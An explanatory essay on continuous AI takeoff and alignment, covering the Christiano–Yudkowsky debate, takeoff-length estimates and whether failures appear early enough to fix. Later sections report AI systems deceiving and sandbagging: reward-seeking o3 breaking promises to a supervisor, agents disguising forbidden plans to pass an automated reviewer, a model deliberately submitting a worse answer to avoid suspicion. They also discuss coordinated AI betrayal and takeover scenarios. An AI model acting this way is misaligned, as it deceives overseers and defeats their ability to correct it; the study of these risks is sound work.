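# Continuous AI takeoff and what it means for alignment

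## What is a continuous takeoff, and why was it thought to make AI safer?

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what the world will look like just before machines far exceed human ability. Some expect slightly weaker systems to have transformed the economy, science and war by then, so that people will already have met milder forms of the dangers and had some chance to correct their mistakes. Others expect AI to have little effect until some system crosses a threshold, after which there will be no chance to correct mistakes. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publicly debated these views in 2008. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of the gradual view, as Scott Alexander recounts in his summary of the later debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*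 (2022).

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, also called soft, smooth or slow, AI advances without large jumps, so at each stage slightly weaker systems have already had almost as large an effect. In a fast takeoff, also called hard or discontinuous, AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming power with little in between. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, even if the harm comes later.

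Writers use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in two different senses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by length. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano classifies them by the order of events. A takeoff of several years can be slow in Christiano's sense and moderate in Bostrom's.

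### Christiano's 2018 essay

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. So Christiano was predicting four years of growth at more than six times the current rate before the first one-year doubling began.

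Christiano's premises were that it is easier to build a worse version of a thing than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have almost as large an impact. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Investors' incentives also favor a continuous takeoff. Suppose a project could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collected enormous profits in the meantime.

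For a given arrival date of overwhelmingly powerful AI, a slow takeoff in this sense brings larger effects sooner. On the fast view, the years before that date look fairly ordinary, while on Christiano's view growth might already have reached 50% a year. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect that date to be later, so measured from today they expect the big effects later. Christiano is right if we count back from the arrival date, and Yudkowsky is right if we count forward from today. Their dispute explains why readers so often take "slow" to mean "far away".

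Christiano also expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. But he disputed that the explosion would start suddenly. He argued that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, which will already have sped up the research.

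### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He mainly disputed the second premise, arguing that a precursor can contain 95% of the technology of a later system and have almost none of its effect. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, but grows exponentially if the average is 1.001. Similarly, chimpanzee brains share most of their machinery with human brains, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

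Even a smooth rise in ability might not produce a smooth rise in visible effects. Regulators can hold back self-driving cars and new medicines for years, but an AI strong enough to ignore regulators would not wait for approval. An AI also has good reason to try nothing suspicious while it can hide only 95% of its activity, and may act once it can hide everything. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay roughly on trend until the end.

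Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. Companies, he argued, will select AI for usefulness from the start, so they will adopt any easy change that makes it much more useful. He gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go: the big gain came when a large laboratory took on a problem on which others had spent little. He expected large, easy gains to be rare once an industry had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right research. The world spent heavily on transport in 1903, he argued, yet the Wright brothers had few competitors in powered flight.

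Alexander found Christiano's answer about chimpanzees persuasive, and thought that someone who predicts a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress should give positive evidence for it. That seems a fair way to assign the burden of proof. But both views lead us to expect nearly the same events until the last moment, so the debaters struggled to find anything to bet on. They eventually chose how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which bears only loosely on takeoff.

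Christiano was never very confident that takeoff would be continuous. He gave about a 30% chance to output doubling in one year with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% to something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario. He had meant that doubling threshold to be more abrupt than anything in history. AI Impacts then found two comparable accelerations in estimates of ancient output, around the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he distrusted those estimates.

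### How long a continuous takeoff might last

A takeoff without jumps can still be short. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by value, and AI that could do all of them. In his model, ability rises steadily with "effective compute", which is the computing power that goes into training, adjusted upward as algorithms improve. Assuming that AI able to do every task arrives by 2100, he gave these odds:

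| What Davidson measured | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks across the economy, main estimate | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research and development only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Tasks across the economy, if full automation needs about 100,000 times less training compute than he assumed | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The model's inputs explain why the odds favor a short takeoff. Davidson guessed that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. He thought effective compute would by then probably be growing more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. AI also contributes to this growth. Davidson estimated that AI research goes about 1.3 times as fast when AI automates 20% of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8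 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this feedback cut the length of takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. He expected going from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, to take less than a year.

Davidson said the odds were in flux. They are useful now mainly for showing that someone could reject all of Yudkowsky's thresholds and still expect the whole transition to happen within four years. Davidson also distinguished what AI can do from what people use it for. If AI is aligned, he expected the transition in capabilities to take about three years, but he expected deployment to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because businesses reorganize slowly, workers resist and people hesitate to hand over decisions.

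### Could the point of no return come before the growth?

If deployment lags that far behind ability, economic output may be a poor warning sign. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made this objection to Christiano's criterion in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that some set of AI abilities will raise world growth after some delay, and that some set, perhaps a different one, will carry people past a point of no return after another delay. The two events need not coincide unless the abilities and the delays are closely related, and Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first.

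Kokotajlo's reasoning is partly about cost, since new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to become cheaper than they are, and firms have to build factories and win over customers. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might still be worth it as the power behind a political faction. Rather than conquer anyone at first, a misaligned AI might only need to help persuade those in charge that its safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid, after which delay would favor it. He also listed routes that involve no scheming AI, such as persuasion tools that wreck public reasoning, or rival states that hoard their best systems and keep them out of the growth figures.

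Kokotajlo pointed to European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output was still following its ancient trend. Growth did not pick up substantially until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying on the analogy, and he says he takes seriously an objection Christiano made to it. He kept his view despite that objection and Christiano's expectation that AI products would reach the market much faster than earlier inventions did, soon enough to raise growth before substantially better versions existed.

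Kokotajlo's objection does not refute the claim that AI technology will improve continuously, but it weakens the case for using economic output to measure that continuity. He proposed judging a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures come first that people can learn from (warning shots), whether the AI systems in use are varied or all copies of one model, how alarmed people are, how many projects are near the frontier, and how strange the world has already become. A takeoff could count as slow by most of these measures and fail Christiano's test, or the reverse. Davidson, who mostly shares Christiano's outlook, gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity.

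### The revenue test in late 2026

Christiano later proposed tracking the annual revenue of general AI systems, which would change earlier than world output. On the slow view, he wrote, these systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth turns explosive. On the fast view the figure is smaller, but nobody had said how much smaller, so he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between $10 million and $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom of the range. Reaching that level without explosive growth would rule out a third of the fast view's probability, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Reaching $100 billion would rule out two thirds, and the factor would be 3.

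Revenue has now passed that mark. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, of about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). These two companies alone total about $131 billion, and Christiano's calculation gives a factor of slightly more than 3.

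Run rates make a growing company's revenue look larger than it is. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, gives sales for July to September that annualize to about $67 billion. The rise is still remarkable. Christiano had expected revenue to reach $10 billion two or three years after his guess, if not sooner. Going from $1 billion to $131 billion takes seven doublings, or roughly one every six months. Reaching $10 trillion would take a little over six more, or about three years at the same pace. That pace may not hold. OpenAI's figure, which Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* attributes to the Wall Street Journal's sources, had barely moved in two months. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that growth may slow sharply.

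Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejects this test because his view concerns a kind of AI nobody has built yet and implies nothing about what other software will earn. He compared the test to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. In his view, today's systems might earn as much as the internet does and then level off. Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that lesser systems will not transform the world first, so the growing impact of those systems must at some point count as evidence against the prediction. He seems right, but that point depends on where Byrnes expects earnings to level off. If Byrnes expects a ceiling between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, $131 billion is hardly any evidence against him.

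The same figures can also count against the slow view. AI revenue is currently around a thousandth of world output, and no four-year doubling of output has begun. If overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived within the next two years, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's own criterion, even if benchmark scores had risen smoothly.

### What people concluded about safety

A continuous takeoff was thought to make AI safer partly because failures should appear first in weaker systems, where they do limited damage and researchers can study them. That would allow iterative alignment, in which researchers try a method, correct what fails and try again on the next system. People disagree about whether the important failures would appear in time. Governments, companies and the public should also be alert to very powerful AI before it arrives, having lived through several years of upheaval. Alexander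 notes that in a fast takeoff, by contrast, alignment theory has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, although whoever builds the first system could act on it without lobbying anybody. He concludes that people who expect a slow takeoff should spend less effort perfecting every technical detail in advance and more on the ability to steer governments and companies.

Weaker AI could help with the safety research itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), drawing on Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argues that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that producing it may take only narrow abilities. Researchers could therefore use a model they trust to help align a slightly stronger one, then use that one on the next. Each step has to be small, as in a continuous takeoff, because a large jump would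 leave researchers using the trusted model to align a system far more capable than it. A commenter on the essay worried that people can check the work only while they are still in some sense smarter than the machine that did it. Davidson's estimates raise a practical concern as well, because if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes less than a year, researchers may get only a few hurried rounds of this process.

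In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, drew a different lesson, about what safety researchers should work on now. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the relevant research and should simply try to solve the problem. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems turn up in ordinary products, and companies put many people to work on them. Safety researchers should then work on the parts of the problem that industry won't fix by default. Shlegeris thought, for instance, that companies would obviously use their current models to help evaluate new ones. In his view, early theorists of such methods had forecast what people would do anyway more than they had invented something new.

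One commenter replied that early work on the core problem is valuable even if takeoff is gradual. Some research needs calendar time as well as people, and if it takes a year longer than the takeoff, it will finish too late however long the takeoff lasts. Ideas also take years to win acceptance, and every group able to build dangerous AI would have to accept the ones this research produces. Another commenter doubted that industry's fixes would carry over, giving the example of a self-driving car made safe by a thousand and one special patches that are useless for anything except cars. Both replies weaken the advice to leave the ordinary problems to industry, but they don't address Shlegeris's observation that the most useful project depends on what other people will notice, and when.

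### Would building sooner make takeoff slower?

The most contested inference from continuity is that AI developers should hurry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many at the company considered short timelines (little time left until human-level AI) and a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument charitably, though neither of its two writers fully accepts the argument. They grant that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, but the argument is that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely.

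One reason is "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. If chips keep improving while AI research stands still, the first group to resume can scale up all at once, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. A ban on large training runs could create such an overhang. The other reason is that coordination might become harder. In 2023 the leading laboratories were few, Western and mostly willing to talk about catastrophic risk, but later there might be more of them, based elsewhere and less willing to talk about it. If a month during takeoff is also worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and regulators can see what they are regulating, it is reasonable to give up some time before takeoff to have more time during it.

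Critics first questioned whether anyone can choose the speed of takeoff. One commenter objected that it depends mostly on the technology, so a company that hurries can be sure only of shortening the timeline. A defender argued that hurrying could still be a good bet by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, a fast takeoff is coming regardless and alignment is hard, so hurrying might cut the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhang matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so hurrying might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is about 25% with hurrying and 3% without it. However, these numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed increase from 5% to 50%.

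Slowing chip production may also limit overhang without the need to hurry AI development. Chips depend on a fragile supply chain spread over several countries, so a few participants could slow the growth of computing power directly, and much less of it would then build up during a pause on AI research. A company that justifies building early as a way to use up the overhang weakens that argument if it also rushes to expand the world's chip supply. The value of waiting also depends on how much a pause now would shorten the takeoff later, which nobody has measured. One commenter guessed that progress in algorithms matters about as much as progress in hardware, in which case a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by about three months. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

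## Would alignment failures show up early enough to be fixed?

Iterative alignment works only if weaker systems fail in ways that people can notice, understand and correct. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time they run a system that could overpower them. But he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. He notes that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and he expects them to get plenty of feedback about which methods work.

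Christiano also conceded that nothing may force companies to solve alignment until it is too late. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, thinks the scientific problem is harder too, because trial and error can destroy the evidence that a problem exists.

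### How trial and error can hide a problem

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that people will probably survive if they can see problems and keep correcting them. The paper therefore recommends that researchers focus on cases where this process fails, which resembles Shlegeris's advice to work on what industry won't fix. The process would fail in a fast takeoff or if an AI deceived its makers, but Wentworth thought it could also fail in more ordinary ways.

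He gives the example of a software executive who wants to reduce errors. The executive pays developers a bonus when their changes reduce the number of error messages on a management dashboard, and docks their pay when the number rises. Developers respond by removing the error messages, so the software still fails, but silently, and customers are no better off. The scheme may get some bugs fixed at first, but the executive no longer has the error messages needed to find the rest.

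Developers do something similar when they train AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's behavior, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. If the raters systematically overlook some fault, training will favor behavior with that fault. This can happen even with a weak model that has no intention of deceiving anyone. One objection is that real companies create such incentives all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that humanity survived only because twentieth-century organizations lacked the power to wipe it out.

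People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The generator passes every test, but none of the tests checks for this. Asking an AI which questions to ask helps only if people can judge the answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy mix gunpowder. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, even if the advisers debate in front of him. Some harms also take decades to appear, as those of leaded gasoline did.

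Finally, some goals are impossible to measure in time. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Wentworth took this example from an earlier essay by Christiano.

The executive's mistake was to use the same number to give rewards and to detect problems. Keeping some tests out of training avoids this mistake, because those tests can still detect problems. It would not have helped with the fusion generator, though, because nobody had thought of the test that was needed.

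### The air-conditioner test

Wentworth had made a similar argument some months earlier in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), using the example of a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. The air conditioner has only one hose, and blowing hot air out of the window through it draws warm outdoor air into the house through every gap. A second hose would solve the problem cheaply, but Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem, even among the one-star reviews. He concluded that markets fix only obvious problems and that waiting a few years does not make the others obvious. He therefore argued that a continuous takeoff makes alignment no easier, at least not by giving people more chances to iterate.

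Christiano disputed the physics. The exhaust is much hotter than the outdoor air that replaces it, so the machine loses only part of its cooling. He estimated the share lost as the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, divided by the difference between exhaust and indoor temperature. With exhaust at 130°F, a room at 80°F and 90°F outside, that is 10/50, or 20%. He put the overall loss on such a day at 25–30%, and thought many buyers would reasonably accept it for an easier setup.

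They agreed that a test could settle part of this. In *Preregistration: Air Conditioner Test* (2022), Wentworth planned to add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his one-hose air conditioner and measure the temperature at nine points in a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano predicted that the gap would be 33–43% larger.

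Both predictions were too high. With the fan on high, the bedroom was 18.7°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.2°F cooler with two, a gain of 19%. On low, the gain was 10%. But the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the difference Wentworth had measured. When he used the switched-off room as the baseline, he estimated that the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling he had expected. The exhaust was also only about 100°F with one hose, and Christiano's formula predicts a large gain at the temperatures Wentworth recorded. Wentworth chose this analysis after seeing the data, and warned readers to be suspicious of it.

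The test provides little evidence about AI. Wentworth had admitted beforehand that he had cherry-picked the example, so even a clear success would not have shown that such flaws are common. Experts also knew about this flaw. The US Department of Energy counted the incoming air in its efficiency rating, although it gave 80% of the weight to a condition in which the air outside was only 3°F warmer than the air inside. Buyers overlooked the flaw, but Wentworth's argument about AI depends on researchers overlooking one. The experiment itself may be better evidence for him than the appliance, because two careful people agreed on a measure in advance and it mostly measured something else. Wentworth discovered this only because he had also taken readings with the machine off.

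### What could people do with the extra time?

Davidson, who had forecast how long takeoff would last, objected to Wentworth's conclusion in an exchange of comments. He argued that extra time is worth having as long as it has some chance of exposing the last fatal problem. Wentworth replied that it would be a miracle if iteration could reveal every fatal problem.

Davidson suggested three uses for a period in which people have powerful AI that still falls short of human level:

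- **Demonstrating problems**, so that leading AI researchers give safety work priority. Wentworth answered that people can demonstrate only problems they can see.
- **Testing methods of alignment** on powerful systems. Wentworth answered that a test helps only if people can detect the method's failures.
- **Using AI to do the research.** Wentworth expected AI to take over the hard parts of alignment research at about the same time as AI research in general, because the two are technically similar. By then, he thought, explosive self-improvement would already have begun.

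Davidson replied that AI able to automate half of both kinds of research would help with alignment before the explosion, though it would also make the explosion come sooner. The leading project might also choose to spend its AI labor on alignment. Wentworth wanted extra time for building mathematical tools that reveal what goes on inside a network, but said the value of more trial and error levels off fast. Another participant recalled him saying that anything beyond about a week made little difference to the odds.

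AI systems now do some alignment research, which provides evidence on Davidson's third use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, in small open models. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

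The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study's evidence on hidden problems is more useful here. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, as in the story of the executive's dashboard. Optimizing several benchmarks from different sources worked much better.

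Chen and colleagues also tried having a trusted model help align a stronger one, a step that plans for using AI to align AI depend on. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit, so the score probably overstates how well the training would work elsewhere.

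So AI already speeds up some alignment research, as Davidson expected. But Wentworth spoke only of the hard parts, and these agents worked on failures that people had already built good tests for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is unknown. They also expect some failures to appear only during days of autonomous work. Experiments on those failures would be slow and expensive, so alignment might fall behind capabilities. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and sometimes by disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer.

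Finding unknown failures takes judgment about which research is worth doing, and AI is much weaker at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, which is only about two standard errors above chance with so few pairs.

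People also find this difficult. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the preferred answers 77% of the time, even though the benchmark keeps only judgments in which the raters felt strongly confident. Christiano argued in 2022 that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. The 77% estimate does not refute him, because judging a proposal differs from checking a finished result, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on human reviewers.

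Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then fail to align the next system while believing they had succeeded.

### Would deceptive AIs give a warning?

Deceptive alignment would make it harder to find and fix alignment failures early, because the AI hides its real aims and behaves well to serve them until it can safely act on them. Christiano thought researchers could study this problem in advance and, if they solved it, could then find any other problems it had concealed. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

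Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that deception might give no warning even in a continuous takeoff. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use copies of the first one, and competitors will imitate a method that they know works. If developers then use that AI to help build its successors, its aims may carry over. Advanced AIs will therefore be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Deceptive near-copies could easily cooperate, and none would need to act before being replaced, because its replacement would probably share its aims. They could wait for the best moment and then act together, leaving people no chance to recover.

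The safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with Hubinger. In 2019 he had said that AI probably would not cause human extinction, mainly because gradual development leaves time to correct mistakes. He argued that systems built with the same algorithms can still end up with different aims if developers adapt them to different tasks. More importantly, he thought Hubinger's story required a hidden jump, in which AIs as a group go from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a perfect betrayal. Without that jump, he expected some AI to try a deception beyond its ability and people to catch it.

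Kokotajlo answered that no jump is needed. He distinguished three skills that could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. But if AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they become good at taking over, they will not try until they are likely to win, so the first attempt will succeed. He compared this to a mutiny. Discontent can spread gradually through a crew, but the captain may still get no warning because the mutineers keep quiet until they are strong enough.

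Shah accepted that there might be no failed attempt at world takeover, but didn't think this mattered much. He expected AIs to deceive people for smaller gains first, as humans do. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Kokotajlo objected that people would punish such an AI or shut it down, so a patient AI would hold off. He did expect smaller deceptions if takeoff was slow and involved many different AIs, but he thought such a takeoff was unlikely.

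By this point they were partly disagreeing about what "warning shot" meant. Kokotajlo had been using it only for cases in which people died or lost millions of dollars. Hubinger required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. Shah also counted laboratory findings if they could produce a consensus among experts. He then gave rough odds for warnings of different sizes, assuming that there are no sudden jumps and that AIs capable of deliberately causing harm on the relevant scale are already doing much of the work while the problem remains unsolved.

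| Size of warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | An assistant falsely says it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

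Shah and Kokotajlo both doubted that people would see a failed takeover, but they disagreed about the middle of the table. Kokotajlo's argument shows that gradual progress does not guarantee a warning there. But it assumes that the skills mature in the right order and that nearly every deceptive AI is patient, since one that misjudged its chances would be enough to give people a warning.

### Early signs in OpenAI's o3

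Recent experiments give some evidence about that order. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a related problem, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it thinks its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward, even when its developers or users want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like an aligned one, so developers cannot tell the two apart by watching ordinary behavior.

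The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Neither set of documents described how an AI had behaved. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it.

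| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version also followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, more than the early version did. These results all come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

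The results support Christiano's view that researchers can find and study such failures well before AI can overpower anyone. They also support Wentworth's account of why ordinary trial and error misses them, because the late version would have looked honest in any test where it believed the grader wanted honesty. The researchers had to suspect the problem and then invent a way to expose it. Fixing it may be even harder, because a reward-seeker trained not to break promises may learn only that graders now check for broken promises.

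As for Kokotajlo's order, o3 was not yet good at hiding its deception. In one example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that it would make the promise and then break it, and called this "explicit deception". Newer models give more reason for concern. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the right answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Findings like these could already count as warning shots under Shah's definition, but not under Hubinger's, because no deployed model caused harm.

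When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and followed the user, so they implanted the beliefs through training instead. They are unsure whether this method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

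## Could one project still gain decisive power?

Noticing that an AI is misaligned helps only if somebody can still stop it. On the gradual view, rivals provide part of that protection. Large jumps in technology are rare, and no single project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world, so other projects and AIs will always be close behind the leader. They could combine against the leader or its AI if either tried to seize control, so nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world.

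Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed this conclusion but accepted the gradual view, including Christiano's slogan that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would still gain a decisive advantage. He worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might use that advantage for conquest, though he did not expect a group of people to do so. He thought a project with an aligned AI might do something more modest, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

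### From a 30-year lead to a four-month lead

Kokotajlo began with the history of weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and those steamships were obsolete a decade or so later. By "obsolete" he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Fighter planes could likewise keep shooting down planes built 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years before. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. But no great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others, so they kept each other in check.

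If technology advances ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as thirty used to. At a hundred times the speed, 0.3 years is enough, or a little under four months. (Christiano had made a similar comparison in 2018, likening a 12-month lead to having airplanes 30 years early.)

People often told Kokotajlo that a project could get that far ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and can use its own secrets plus everything published. The project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the others together discover far more, because it can use their published work and they can't use its secrets. Its lead also grows, since it adds to its secrets slightly faster than the runner-up.

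Secrets can still get out through leaks, spying or sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, because people and institutions would stay much the same while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't think the pressure to earn money would grow as fast as research sped up. DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year, so he thought a leading project could run on money from investors or government for about five years. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company.

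In the scenario Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. One of them has a one-year lead, which leaks and sales cut to six months. He equated those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but the conversion he used elsewhere in the essay gives only 5 to 50 years. By that conversion, the lead reaches the 30-year mark only if the takeoff is at least 60 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

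### Supply lines, size and trade

One commenter objected that the Germany of 1939 could not have fought for long in 1910, because it depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, and its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany could conquer western Europe first and use the industry there. The commenter answered that European industry in 1910 produced too little fuel and steel, and of too low a quality, to keep a modern army moving. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

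The same objection applies to AI. A company with software far ahead of its time would still run it on chips from ordinary suppliers, so it would not have the same lead in everything it needed. The commenter also pointed to the US invasion of Afghanistan, a country whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The invasion still failed politically, so the ability to defeat an army does not guarantee the ability to rule.

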